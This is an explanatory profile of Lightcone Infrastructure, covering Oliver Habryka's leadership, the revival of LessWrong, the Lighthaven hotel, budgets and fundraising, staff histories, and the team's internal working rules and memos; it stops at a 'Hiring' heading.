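# Who runs Lightcone Infrastructure: Oliver Habryka, his staff and how they work

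## Who founded Lightcone, and how has Oliver Habryka led it?

Oliver Habryka founded the Lightcone Infrastructure team in 2017 and has run it ever since. Lightcone is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with a core team of about half a dozen people. It runs LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It also runs Lighthaven, a former hotel that it rents out for conferences and residencies. Much of this work serves the rationality community, the people and groups that grew up around LessWrong, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area.

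### Reviving LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on those dangers, stopped maintaining it around 2012. Habryka wrote in a 2024 funding application on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects, that by 2016 the site had outdated software, no dedicated moderators and about a quarter of its peak activity. In 2017 he decided to write forum software from scratch. He launched it late that year and recruited a team to develop it. The AI Alignment Forum followed in 2018.

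Well-informed people expected him to fail. Scott Alexander, one of the old site's best-known writers, predicted in an August 2017 comment that the revival would not work. Nate Soares of MIRI bet against it and conceded only in 2021, saying the results had looked "pretty ambiguous" for a year or two. By 2024, most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level and about double the old site's peak, according to Habryka's appeal to donors, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). The comparison with the peak is fairer, because the site had very little activity left in 2017.

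The name Lightcone came four years in. By then the team had built grant-making software for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he gives much of his money. It had also run a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people working on extinction risk, and opened an office. In Habryka's *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), the announcement of the change, he recalled telling a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team should make LessWrong's top priority. His colleagues laughed, and he concluded that the name had to go. (A light cone, in physics, is the region of space and time that light from a given point can reach. Habryka liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe people might one day fill.)

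Habryka at first treated the failing website as what held the community back. By 2021 he no longer thought a good website was enough, and he wanted the team to look after the whole network of people around it. He divided the staff into a site team for LessWrong, which Ruby Bloom led, and a campus team for physical spaces.

### From CFAR project to separate charity

For most of the team's history, its fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning. The team was not a separate legal entity, so CFAR received donations and employed staff on its behalf.

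The separation took place in 2024. Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. dates from 2022 but had only $50 at the start of 2024, according to its 2024 tax filing on Siviq, a website of nonprofit records. During that year it took over the programme from CFAR, received about $1.58 million and spent about $820,000. Habryka and most of his colleagues stayed on CFAR's payroll in the meantime, and CFAR invoiced the new charity for their time. Habryka gave up his salary until December.

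Throughout 2024 Habryka was also the only voting member of the board. In January 2025 he selected and approved two independent trustees, Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now have formal standing to question him as chief executive. Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures team, which became one of Lightcone's main collaborators that spring.

It is less clear whether anyone shares the leadership. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who sits on CFAR's board, named "Oliver Habryka and Rafe Kennedy" as Lightcone's leaders in his advice to donors. The 2024 filing lists Habryka as executive director and Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg as principal officer and the person who keeps the books. However much of the daily management Kennedy does, Habryka seems to make the larger decisions himself. When Lightcone closed its office in 2023, his colleague Ben Pace told the members that "Oliver has decided" and added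 that he agreed. In 2025 the team spent about eight staff-months rebuilding the code behind LessWrong, a choice Habryka called controversial among his staff.

### The chief executive's work

In 2021 Habryka wrote that he spent most of his time on management but still fixed bugs, answered support requests and wrote code. He reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, and in 2025 he spent a lot of time moderating it, which included announcing some prominent bans.

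Raising money has taken a growing share of Habryka's attention. The estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, sued Lightcone over grants from the FTX Future Fund. FTX's founders had given heavily to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Habryka wrote in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* that the legal defence took most of his energy in 2023. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15 percent on lawyers.

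He has a second post outside the organisation. As a fund manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, he judges other people's applications, and by his own estimate this took 10 to 20 percent of his time over the five years to 2024. It cost Lightcone something too. Because of the conflict of interest, Lightcone had by then never applied to that fund or to its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. (It did receive a grant from the latter in 2025.)

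Habryka takes an unusually broad view of his job. Since early 2021 he has held that Lightcone should take responsibility for the success of the whole community working on AI risk, and do whatever important work nobody else is doing. This helps explain why a team of web developers came to own a hotel. The work has also included inquiries into other organisations. He and Pace spent more than 200 hours looking into the collapse of Leverage Research, a group with ties to the same community, and he interviewed more than 15 people about FTX.

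### The hotel

When the team interviewed LessWrong users about what held back their thinking, more and more of them mentioned trouble finding collaborators and getting good feedback in person. New forum features could do little about either problem. The pandemic lockdowns were also ending, and Habryka saw a chance to build something better than what had existed before.

After a year or two of running rented offices, Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million in 2022, and spent about $6 million renovating it. Tallinn lent Lightcone the money for the purchase. Habryka described the debt as "~$16MM-or-a-hotel" in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a comment thread on the effective altruism movement's web forum. The interest is $1 million a year.

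Habryka had run the first EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference, and led the team that made it an annual series, but neither he nor his staff had managed a large building project. He bet that the people who had built LessWrong could learn to do it. He thinks conferences go wrong when people stand in hallways and conversations grow to 20 or more, so Lighthaven has many small nooks that hold about eight people at most, which makes groups break up by themselves. Its separate buildings around a shared courtyard also let newcomers attend a programme without disturbing the researchers who work there every day. The team had struggled with such disturbances in its offices.

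Habryka's forecasts for the campus were wrong in an instructive way. For 2024 he expected $1 million in revenue and $800,000 in upkeep. Revenue reached $1.8 million and upkeep $1.6 million, so after interest the loss came out at $800,000, exactly as planned. For 2025 he forecast that the campus would break even on revenue of $2.6 million. It took in about $3.2 million, but its costs rose to $3.6 million. Demand has beaten his expectations two years running, and so have expenses. (About $300,000 of the 2025 bill was property tax, which he hopes to recover through an exemption.)

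### The closing of the Lightcone Offices

While builders were working on the hotel, Habryka shut down the Lightcone Offices, the project that had led to it. The offices had opened in Berkeley in August 2021 as a shared workplace for people concerned with AI risk, rationality and effective altruism. About 500 to 600 people used them in all. Rent for one floor was $70,000 a month, and food and drink cost another $35,000. Lightcone rented two floors for five or six months. Habryka put the total cost at about $3 million.

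In early 2023 Pace announced that the offices would close by the end of March. The team had planned to move the offices into the hotel, but Pace wrote in a comment on LessWrong's *open and welcome thread february 2023* (2023) that Habryka had decided to make "a clean break" and rethink Lightcone's relationships. Pace and Habryka then published their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023).

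Their reasons differed. Pace later said that for most of the period he had thought the people in the office well worth supporting, and that he wanted to move on mainly because the team could do something greater with its time. Habryka doubted that the office was doing any good. He believed that ideas and people from these communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leading AI laboratories of the time, and he would have felt better about a world without those laboratories. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to build powerful AI to gain influence, and then to behave more carefully than its rivals. That plan depended on trust in Anthropic's leaders, and he wrote that he had only a "marginally better ability" to distinguish their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he argued, Anthropic was one more competitor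 in an arms race. He also worried that much of the work of building up these communities, including his own, had been "bad for the world".

According to another of the published messages, projects such as FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn on the community's resources without sharing its principles, while projects that did share them, such as MIRI and CFAR, had closed or gone without support. A commenter on the effective altruism forum found this inconsistent, because if the community's main effect had been to speed up AI, MIRI and CFAR bore much of the responsibility. The objection weakens the division into good and bad institutions, but it matters less to the decision to close the office. Spending $3 million on an office that amplifies a community makes sense only to someone who thinks the community does good on balance, and Habryka was no longer confident that it did.

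The break was also only partial, because Lighthaven went on to host many of the same kinds of people, now mostly as paying customers. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, brought in about $1.2 million of the campus's revenue in 2025.

Habryka's break with effective altruism as an institution went further. He had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, in 2015, and his team wrote the software that runs its forum. He later stopped posting there and advised others to do the same. In his farewell, he said that a closed group of leaders who had produced little intellectual work controlled the movement, and that argument no longer changed what its organisations did. He wrote on his profile that his best guess was that effective altruism at large "is causing large harm for the world", though he still thought many of its principles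 were important.

### The turn to websites

In 2025 the team also began designing websites for other people's arguments about AI. The largest was AI 2027, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, which the AI Futures team published in April. Lightcone designed and built the site, which drew about five million visitors that year, compared with 4.2 million for LessWrong, although LessWrong's visitors viewed more than twice as many pages. Lightcone then worked on the website and marketing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

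Habryka argued for the change by saying that the best thing he knew how to do was to help more people, especially decision-makers, understand that AI would matter enormously, and probably soon. He took on AI 2027 because he valued a concrete story that people could argue with, though he thought its timelines were too short and its hopeful ending was far too optimistic. The AI Futures team paid about $100,000, which was less than the cost of the staff time.

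Habryka gave Lightcone about 30 percent of the credit for the project's impact, while the AI Futures team estimated closer to 15 percent. Both figures are guesses by interested parties. Visitor numbers don't show whether the attention did any good, and Habryka conceded that this was far from obvious.

*Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should change course, fits the pattern less well. Lightcone built the report's website within a week, charging market rates and working about three all-nighters. In *Open Thread 413* on his blog, Alexander told readers that Lightcone had designed this one "for some reason". Habryka said the reason was that the future depends to an uncomfortable degree on how well the United States is governed. He also said he did not generally want Lightcone to do this kind of political work. The report's team stated that hiring Lightcone did not mean they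 endorsed Lightcone's views.

His distrust of the AI companies could also complicate what Lightcone does next. In late 2025 he expected Anthropic employees to start giving away billions of dollars a year, and he wanted to build systems to help donors spend that money well. Lightcone had worked on grant-making software for more than seven years, but he acknowledged that Lightcone's "relatively adversarial stance" toward the AI companies made it an awkward choice to distribute their employees' wealth.

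### The budget and the 2026 fundraiser

Lightcone spent $3.1 million in donations in 2025: about $400,000 to cover Lighthaven's shortfall, $1.7 million on LessWrong and everything else, and $1 million on an interest payment deferred from the year before. For 2026 Habryka needed about $2 million to carry on as before, and he wrote that with less than $1.4 million he expected to close Lightcone and sell the campus. Most of the money has to come from individuals, because the FTX Future Fund no longer exists and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Habryka attributes Good Ventures' decision to concern for reputation rather than doubts about the work. SFF still gives, but at half the usual rate until that offsets an advance that helped pay for the FTX settlement. The public donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's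 *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,458,355 from 69 supporters against a goal of $2 million. The average is about $21,000, so a few large gifts probably made up most of the total. The page may not count donations made by other routes, but the total it shows is more than $540,000 short of the goal and about $58,000 above the level below which Habryka expected to close. For a result in that range, he had planned to mortgage a property that Lightcone owns next to Lighthaven, which would cost roughly $70,000 a year in interest.

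## Who else has worked there, and who has left?

Lightcone's largest expense is paying its core staff, several of whom worked with Habryka before the organisation took its present name. When Habryka announced the name in October 2021, Jim Babcock was on neither the site team, which Ruby Bloom led, nor the campus team. Lightcone paid him as an independent contributor to LessWrong's open-source software.

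In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* Habryka advertised for a programmer to work on LessWrong, a generalist for the campus team, and someone to take charge of the S-Process, the team's grant-making software. He also invited anyone who wanted to build a campus for 1,000 people to get in touch. One reader said the generalist job would be a dream job if staff didn't have to live in Berkeley, and suggested an office in New York or another city. A member of the team replied that success in five to ten years would mean a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and others of 50 to 200 elsewhere, but five years later Lighthaven is the only campus.

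Lightcone has also loosened its two-team structure. It now changes its teams and their leaders every few weeks, so a title from 2021 doesn't reliably show what someone does today.

### The long-serving staff

The staff page of LessWrong lists seven people, including Habryka. Its text seems to date from between April 2022 and Lightcone's separation from CFAR in 2024, so the list is not current. Most of the seven wrote a few lines about how they came to the job, and said they had spent years reading LessWrong or organising meetings of its readers first.

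Ben Pace read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, in 2011, when he was 14, and has contributed to LessWrong since then. At 19 he ran an EA Global conference with Jacob Lagerros, a future colleague, and he says it taught him more than his computer science degree from Oxford. The two later published printed books of the best new writing on LessWrong. Pace also helped Habryka investigate Leverage Research and told members that the Lightcone Offices would close.

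His most recent project is Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven whose participants must publish a blog post every day for a month. He and Habryka seem to have planned it together, since a commenter on the announcement, *The Inkhaven Residency*, wondered what "Ben/Oli have in mind". In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend the first one. They wrote almost 30 percent of that month's posts on LessWrong, and their posts earned an average of 50 points in readers' votes, against 27.8 for everyone else's. That difference can't all be due to the programme, because people who pay to spend a month writing are likely to be keener and more practised than the average user. A second residency, in April 2026, had 55 writers. Pace and Lucie Philippon hosted a public fair for it, and the residents had written more than 800 posts by then, according to the fair's ticket page, Luma's *The Inkhaven Fair*.

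Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, has organised LessWrong activities since 2011. His first project was the Secular Solstice, a midwinter celebration for people without a religion, and he helped groups around the world to hold their own. He had worked at Spotify, the music streaming company, and treats programming almost as an afterthought in his own description ("I guess also I code?"). The staff page places him in the core team for LessWrong, but his work has extended to the campus. In October 2023 he posted the advertisement for someone to lead events and run the venue at Lighthaven, as LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) records. (That page is a list of posts about the organisation, which began in 2021 and has grown since.)

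Arnold also writes that he has become more interested in raising his own standards of reasoning and helping others do the same. During the fundraiser of late 2024, one reader had the impression that at least one member of staff was developing new rationality training, and doubted that an organisation struggling to survive had time for it. The reader may have been referring to Arnold's work. The objection has some force if Lightcone's job is to keep a website and a campus open, but less if its job is to help the people who use them think better, which was LessWrong's original purpose.

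Ruby (Ruben) Bloom found LessWrong in 2012 by searching for the word "singularity". One of the first posts he read attacked academic philosophy, which he was studying. It annoyed him until he noticed that he agreed with all of it. He organised meetings in Melbourne, mentored at a dozen CFAR workshops, and worked as a data scientist and product manager before joining the LessWrong team in 2019. Two years later he was leading it. In the year to mid-2023, three core staff and a contractor worked on LessWrong, which cost about $1.2 million, including hosting, equipment and prizes.

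It is harder to tell how long Bloom kept that position. The staff page still lists Habryka as the project lead for LessWrong, but the wording looks older than the 2021 reorganisation. Lightcone later took to changing team leaders every few weeks, which leaves little room for a permanent head of the site. Bloom may therefore have stayed at Lightcone but changed roles without an announcement.

Jim Babcock, who posts as jimrandomh, was already known in the community for writing a Petrov Day ceremony, which he put on a website for local groups to follow. The day, 26 September, honours Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American nuclear attack to be a false alarm. In his 2024 application on Manifund, Habryka wrote that Babcock had devised the ceremony before "joining LessWrong" and now updated it as part of his work there. That suggests a closer tie than in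 2021, when Lightcone paid him as an outside contributor, but it doesn't establish that he had become an employee. The LessWrong code he works on also runs the effective altruism movement's forum and the Progress Forum, a site about technological and economic progress.

Robert Mushkatblat, who came later, discovered LessWrong in 2012 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online. He interned briefly at MIRI the next year, which he writes mainly convinced him not to go into academia. He became a software engineer and from 2017 ran the LessWrong meetings in Los Angeles. In April 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity", an essay extremely pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving AI. Mushkatblat calls it the "sharp poke" he needed to do something about the problem himself. He became responsible for technical leadership at LessWrong.

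There is much less public information about Rafe Kennedy, which is odd for someone Mowshowitz named as one of Lightcone's two leaders. Habryka reprinted Mowshowitz's recommendation in December 2025 without correcting it, so he presumably had no strong objection to that description. The staff page lists Kennedy without a biography, among the people who work on things other than LessWrong. In 2024 Kennedy answered a donor's question on Manifund about one of Lightcone's projects.

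Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is not on the staff. A team member told a reader that Yudkowsky advises occasionally but no longer helps run the site, presumably because he would rather spend the time on his research at MIRI. (MIRI owns the web address lesswrong.com, according to the staff page.) The same person said that the team was considering a board for LessWrong, and that Yudkowsky could have a seat if he wanted one. He was not one of the two independent trustees Habryka appointed to Lightcone in 2025.

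### Who has left

Jacob Lagerros is the best-known former member of staff. He posted as jacobjacob and later as Bird Concept, and gave his occupation on the staff page as "Deschlepifier", meaning someone who gets rid of schleps, or tedious chores. He led a team at Lightcone in 2022, and that September he wrote one post about how the team got things done and another about how he bought things that Lightcone wanted quickly.

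By late 2023 he was working on the website. In November he announced a feature to help users find partners for written dialogues, and in December he asked users how they felt about LessWrong, a question that drew 287 comments. His last known project at Lightcone was Chord, an experiment in using AI to help groups make decisions. The first version was a chat application for small choices, such as which film to watch or which tool to buy for a shared workshop. Habryka hoped that later versions could help people agree on much larger matters, including regulating AI effectively or not building it at all. Chord had one full-time employee when Habryka described it in 2024, and around the middle of that year Kennedy told the curious donor that "Jacob's been working on that".

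Lagerros is now chief executive of Ulyssean, a company he started in 2025 that makes software and hardware for running AI data centres. A short biography by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First also mentions advising on AI security at the White House, but gives no date or reason for his leaving Lightcone. He probably left between mid-2024 and the end of 2025.

According to the same biography, Lagerros "cofounded Lightcone". Habryka describes himself as the only founder and dates the start to 2017. Both can be right if Lagerros counts from 2021, when the LessWrong team took on a wider purpose and a new name. The biography's description of Lightcone as an AI research organisation is harder to defend. Lightcone provides websites and buildings for researchers, and a research institute of its own was still only an idea when Habryka raised it in 2024.

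By contrast, Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, seems to have handed over authority without ever cutting his ties. He studied physics, economics and operations research, and worked as a data scientist before moving to the Bay Area for a job at MIRI. According to Arnold's account on the staff page, people made several half-hearted attempts to save the old LessWrong when it was dying, until someone noticed that nobody had a mandate to make sweeping changes. Someone proposed Vaniver, others agreed, and "Vaniver became king".

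Arnold is joking, but the episode helps explain how a small new team could rebuild an established forum without a long argument about who had the right to do it. Someone the users had accepted could give the team permission. Graves's entry gives his title as "BDFL" ("benevolent dictator for life"), a term open-source programmers use for a founder who has the last word on a project. Arnold adds that Graves is now "the meta-king" and that his authority "flows through us". In practice, the page lists Graves with the moderators, apart from the paid team, and gives no date for the change.

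### How many people work there

Habryka has published several counts of the core staff, usually while asking for money. They don't all measure quite the same thing.

| Period | Core staff | Cost of core staff |
|---|---|---|
| Year to mid-2023 | about 5.5 on the three main projects, plus Habryka | not given separately |
| Budget for the year from mid-2023 | 9 | $1.6 million |
| Mid-2024 | 7 | $1.6 million |
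| Budget for 2025 | 6 | $1.4 million |
| Between November 2025 and August 2026 | 7 | not given |

The figure for the year to mid-2023 is low partly because it leaves out anyone who worked only on smaller projects, but it does show how thinly Lightcone spread its people. Two core staff and two contractors worked on the hotel renovation for nine months. A contractor worked on the offices, and one employee spent half their time on them.

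The fall from nine to seven is probably real, although the nine may have included people Habryka still hoped to hire. Lightcone's annual spending dropped from about $8 million to $3 million at the same time, so he protected the core team from most of the cuts. He has not said who the other two were. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* he described the team's history as slow, consistent growth, with about one hire a year for six years leading to a core team of seven. That account is right about the pace of hiring but doesn't mention that the team shrank.

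The text of the same late 2024 appeal lists seven core staff, but Habryka's budget in the comments lists six. He copied the sentence about seven people word for word from his Manifund application a few months earlier, so six is probably the more recent figure. The salary budget fell by about $200,000 between the application and the appeal, roughly the cost of one person. Lagerros's departure could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

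A count of six or seven also leaves out the venue staff and other specialists Lightcone needs to run. For 2025 Habryka budgeted $240,000 for operations and sales at Lighthaven, $200,000 for repairs and maintenance staff, $320,000 for porters and cleaners, and $330,000 for dedicated software and accounting staff. These total $1.09 million, more than three-quarters of the budget for the core team. These staff also free the core team for other work. Habryka expected the generalists to spend about 65 percent of their time in 2025 on LessWrong, even though the campus was by far the larger business.

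One reader divided the $1.4 million staff budget by six people, got about $230,000 each, and asked whether the staff had considered halving their salaries. The budget also covers payroll costs, so the average salary was lower, at about $190,000, and the median was about $160,000. Habryka's rule is to pay people 70 percent of what they could earn in a similar job in industry, and he did not think it made sense to ask them to accept less.

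The rule dates back to at least 2021, when a commenter criticised it from the other side. They argued that few people will take a pay cut for a cause, so an organisation that depends on them can't grow, and that it ends up paying people less the more they share its aims. Another commenter replied that Lightcone also competes with other charities, many of which pay worse. Habryka keeps the team small on purpose, so its size doesn't settle whether the rule prevents growth. He thinks a few people who have worked together for years can change direction more easily than a large staff.

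He has since started recruiting again. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Lightcone is hiring a generalist, a designer, and a campus operations co-lead* mentions a "core team of 7 generalists", without naming them, and describes the search as the first active one in almost two years. The advertisement is undated, but it cites a series of essays that Habryka began publishing in November 2025, and it appeared no later than August 2026.

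Only one of the three vacancies is for another core generalist. The second is for a senior designer who will manage whole website projects, because several groups a month were asking for something like AI 2027. Habryka expected to work more closely with the designer than with many of his existing core staff. The third is for someone to share the work of running Lighthaven. Habryka's list of recent tasks on the campus includes setting prices for conferences, unblocking a toilet during an event, programming the room-booking software, and hiring architects to apply for city permits.

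## How does so small a team do so many kinds of work?

Lightcone's generalists mostly work on one project at a time, and they learn enough of each new trade to do some of the work themselves. Jacob Lagerros published his team's working rules as *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done* (2022). In November 2025 Habryka began publishing the Lightcone Principles, edited versions of his memos to the staff about how they work.

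Lagerros wrote the rules for his colleagues and published them because someone offered to pay him to. He described himself as "an early founder who hasn't built anything truly great yet" and asked readers not to make too much of his advice. He doubted that speeches about moving fast and taking responsibility change what people do. He wanted instructions concrete enough for a manager to pass down a long chain of command without anyone having to ask what they meant.

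### "Blockers are death"

Most of Lagerros's rules follow from his first one, "blockers are death". A blocker is anything that stops someone from working on the team's top priority, often a colleague who hasn't answered a question yet. Because consensus is slow, one person leads the team and makes every decision they haven't explicitly delegated. On Monday the leader tells everyone the top priority. Nobody may schedule meetings in advance for the block of time that follows, so that anyone who can help with the priority is available. The team holds all meetings with outsiders on one day, at first Tuesday, because when these are scattered across the week, two colleagues who need each other are seldom free at the same time.

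Lagerros explained the value of fast replies with the example of booking a flight. He needs the password for a travel site from Alice and the company's card details from Bob. Bob has to check with Carol before giving them out, and Dave knows of a better site. If each of them takes a day to reply, questions and answers take days to pass along the chain, and the booking takes about a week, almost all of it spent waiting. If they all reply immediately, the same work takes a minute.

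He therefore expected staff to answer direct messages almost immediately. They could also walk into a colleague's meeting with a question that takes a minute to answer, unless the meeting was with "the literal President of the United States". Nobody worked remotely, and each team shared a room, where people could ask questions out loud or put on headphones to concentrate. Everyone worked full-time, because part-time staff lose track of events and keep others waiting while they are away. Lagerros thought a person working 40 hours a week was much more than twice as valuable as one working 20, at least until overwork set in.

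Lagerros also encouraged people to work in pairs. This meant the team worked on fewer tasks at once, but he cared more about how quickly it finished its top priority. A partner catches silly mistakes and keeps the other person focused on the goal. Afterwards, two people understand the task, so one can be away without holding everybody up.

He banned email within the team and discouraged private messages. Instead, each pair of colleagues had its own chat channel, which the whole team could read. New recruits could read the channels to learn who was responsible for what, and anyone who knew the answer to a colleague's question could join in. Managers could see work as it happened, so nobody had to produce something impressive for a weekly meeting. Lagerros imagined an employee looking for a retreat venue who ranks 300 Berkeley hotels on nine measures in a spreadsheet. The employee could have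 found one much sooner by posting three links and reading a few comments. Lagerros kept private messages for things like personal criticism, and thought once a week was too often to send one.

In a later review, Raymond Arnold described how the rules had changed. Lightcone moved its meeting day to Thursday because Tuesday meetings broke the momentum from Monday. It also outgrew having a channel for each pair of staff, which takes 21 channels for a team of seven and 91 for a team of 14. The staff mostly switched to one channel per person, such as "raemon-wall", where people leave messages for Arnold. The priorities set on Monday had become somewhat looser than on Lagerros's team.

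Arnold still strongly supported working close together, and said that being even one room away made a significant difference. He valued pairing more than Lagerros had. Pairing kept him working long after his attention would otherwise have flagged, and it spread skills around the team. He suspected that people who stop pairing feel more productive at first, then start avoiding difficult work without noticing. He likes to give and receive very exact instructions, down to which corner of the screen to click, though some of his colleagues find this hard. Pairs now usually share a screen by video call, even when they are in the same room, to avoid straining their necks.

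### Interruptions and chaos

The obvious objection is that constant interruptions make it hard to concentrate. One reader who had worked at several fast-growing companies with similar habits hated the interruptions but admitted that everything moved faster. The reader and almost all their colleagues spent 40 hours a week being interrupted, then did another 20 to 30 hours of concentrated work in the evenings.

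Ruby Bloom, who led the site team, described a milder version of the same thing. He cared a lot about protecting his team from interruptions. The team had only three people, two of whom usually worked as a pair, so they seldom blocked each other. But when someone was waiting on a colleague, it was most likely to be Bloom, as leader, so he kept himself available during the day and did his own concentrated work outside regular hours.

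Someone on the team conceded that the method "does mess with deep work", then defended it with a passage from Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup*. Ries describes a designer who completes thirty drawings alone before handing them to the engineers. The engineers then interrupt the designer with questions anyway, and by that point some of the drawings may need redoing. The argument is good when other people have to build on the work, but weaker for something like a long essay. Even a colleague who did most of their concentrated work in pairs found it very hard to write long texts with someone else.

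The ban on remote work is based on the team's own experience, and other people's experience differs. In the comments on *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, a strategy consultant who had worked with dozens of organisations reported no link between their office arrangements and their effectiveness. Manifold, a prediction-market company with founders in two cities, managed with a daily one-hour meeting. A scientist in drug discovery made a similar case for experienced part-time staff, who in that field often divide their time among several projects. Lagerros's rules make most sense when everyone is working on the same urgent thing, as during the hotel renovation. He thought they were less suited to a team maintaining an existing system.

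Another reader wrote that Lightcone ran on a "very chaotic/heroic model" and hoped that a steadier organisation would publish its own rules. Staff disagreed about whether this was fair. One confirmed that Lightcone was very chaotic and sometimes worked heroic hours, but saw no reason why a team working 40 hours a week rather than 80 couldn't use most of the same rules. Another objected that Lightcone had plenty of structure, process and principles. The reply was that priorities changed suddenly and people sometimes dropped tasks because they had taken on too many, although this might be normal for a start-up. Both sides can be right, because Lagerros's rules govern how people pursue a priority, and a team can follow them strictly while its priorities keep changing.

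### "Do not hand off what you cannot pick up"

Fast replies help only if somebody knows the answer. Habryka dealt with that problem in his second memo, "Do not hand off what you cannot pick up", which is about delegation. He thinks delegation goes wrong in three ways:

- **The manager can't judge the work.** They will probably choose someone incompetent, and even a capable person may become careless once they realise that nobody can tell. A manager who tries to prevent this by setting an impossible standard drives people to quit or to lie about their results.
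- **An outsider controls a crucial task.** If the whole project ends up waiting for that task, the manager can do little to speed it up. The outsider also gains power from being indispensable, and so has a reason to stop anyone else from learning the job.
- **The delegate builds something that outlives its purpose.** They may automate the task badly or hire people to do it, and the result can be a small department that works to preserve itself.

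Habryka says he has seen ten-person organisations in which three people worked in a department that should not have existed. He has also seen people at Lightcone enjoy being the only one who understood some technical matter, which harmed everyone else.

Habryka's rule is that staff should not delegate a task they don't know how to perform, unless they really have to or the task is highly specialised. Anyone who lacks the time or aptitude to learn it must find another way to prevent the failures that such delegation can cause. Staff need only basic competence, and they should hand work to people who are ten times faster, as long as they could take it back if necessary.

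Habryka gives three examples. When a toilet is blocked, a staff member should get a plumber to explain the repair, then do it themselves. Next time they can leave the job to a plumber, because they will know how long it should take. When FTX's estate sues, they should hire a bankruptcy lawyer but also prepare a defence with AI language models, and go through it with the lawyer until they understand the main constraints. When database searches are slow, they should read about indexes, the structures that let a database find a record without checking every one, before hiring an expert. He accepts that this may delay a new feature by a week.

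Readers objected that specialisation exists for a good reason. One asked who would be sending the event invoices while the events manager was mending the toilet. Habryka replied that learning takes less time than people think. He reckons that four or five repairs alongside a plumber, about two hours in all, teach someone to solve most common problems. After that, a five-minute repair replaces half an hour of phoning around. On these figures, the lessons save more time than they take after about five more repairs, or much sooner if they prevent someone from hiring a plumber who floods the bathroom. That is plausible on a campus with many bathrooms. But nobody expects to use bankruptcy law again after the lawsuit, so the reason to learn some has to be how much money a badly supervised lawyer could lose.

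Safety also limits what staff do themselves. Habryka does not encourage them to install electrical wiring, even if they know how, but he wants them to understand the steps. He guesses he spent 20 hours learning the basics of renovating a kitchen, and says it made him much better at finding good contractors.

Another reader argued that doing a job and managing the people who do it are separate skills, since excellent salespeople often make poor sales managers. Habryka offered to bet at high odds that the two are strongly correlated. The reader replied that Habryka might be looking only at the successes, since good engineering managers may all be good engineers even if most good engineers would manage badly. That is a fair criticism of promoting people for their technical skill, but Habryka's rule depends only on the weaker claim that ignorance of a task makes someone worse at supervising it.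 A supporter of the rule said that to hire people in the top 10 percent at something, an organisation needs someone it trusts in the top 25 percent, and that in many fields one or two weeks of study are enough to reach the top 25 percent.

It is doubtful that any of this would work in a large organisation. One reader imagined a chief executive who had time only to learn other people's jobs. Habryka granted a "pretty decent chance" that the rule doesn't scale and said he had not chosen it for an organisation of hundreds. He spends about 20 percent of his own time on such learning. Others suggested that each manager need understand only the work one level below them, and one had seen the approach succeed in companies of 100 people. Lagerros's rule of having a single top priority is less likely to scale because, as one reader pointed out, Tesla's solar roof installers and car programmers can't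 sensibly share one.

### The other memos

A manager who understands a task can also explain it better. In *Question the Requirements* (2025), the first of the published memos, Habryka tells managers to provide a sketch of a solution, as concrete as possible, and the broader goal behind it. The person who takes on the task should then throw the sketch away and work out from the goal what to do. Habryka wants managers to write the sketch anyway because he thinks that abstract descriptions of a goal usually fail and that a rough plan best conveys what the manager wants.

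*Aim for single piece flow*, his eighth memo, takes its name from manufacturing and makes much the same point as Ries's thirty drawings. A team that finishes many things at once can't use what it learned from one to improve the others. During the hotel renovation, Lightcone tried to finish one room before starting the next. After each room, the team reviewed what had worked and what had taken longer than expected. The contractors weren't used to this and had to change much of how they worked. Habryka believes the renovation could not have succeeded otherwise, though this can't be tested.

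In "Close open loops" he estimates that Lightcone can keep eight to ten streams of work going, but already struggles with that many. This is more than one per member of the seven-person core team, so a "top priority" can't mean that everything else stops. To save attention, he advises setting reminders as far apart as is tolerable. A reminder to check in with Lighthaven's neighbours, for instance, might come every quarter rather than every month.

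The memo on automation begins by warning staff to check whether the task is necessary. Automating a necessary task helps a small team more than a large one, because half of one person's time is about 7 percent of a core team of seven but a negligible share of a company of thousands. The remaining titles are mostly advice, such as "Put numbers on stuff, all the time". One urges staff to warn people early when something is going to fail, and another holds that extra effort often brings increasing returns. The list that Lightcone Infrastructure gives to job applicants also includes a memo on keeping secrets and ends with one called "Be Naughty".

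### Hiring

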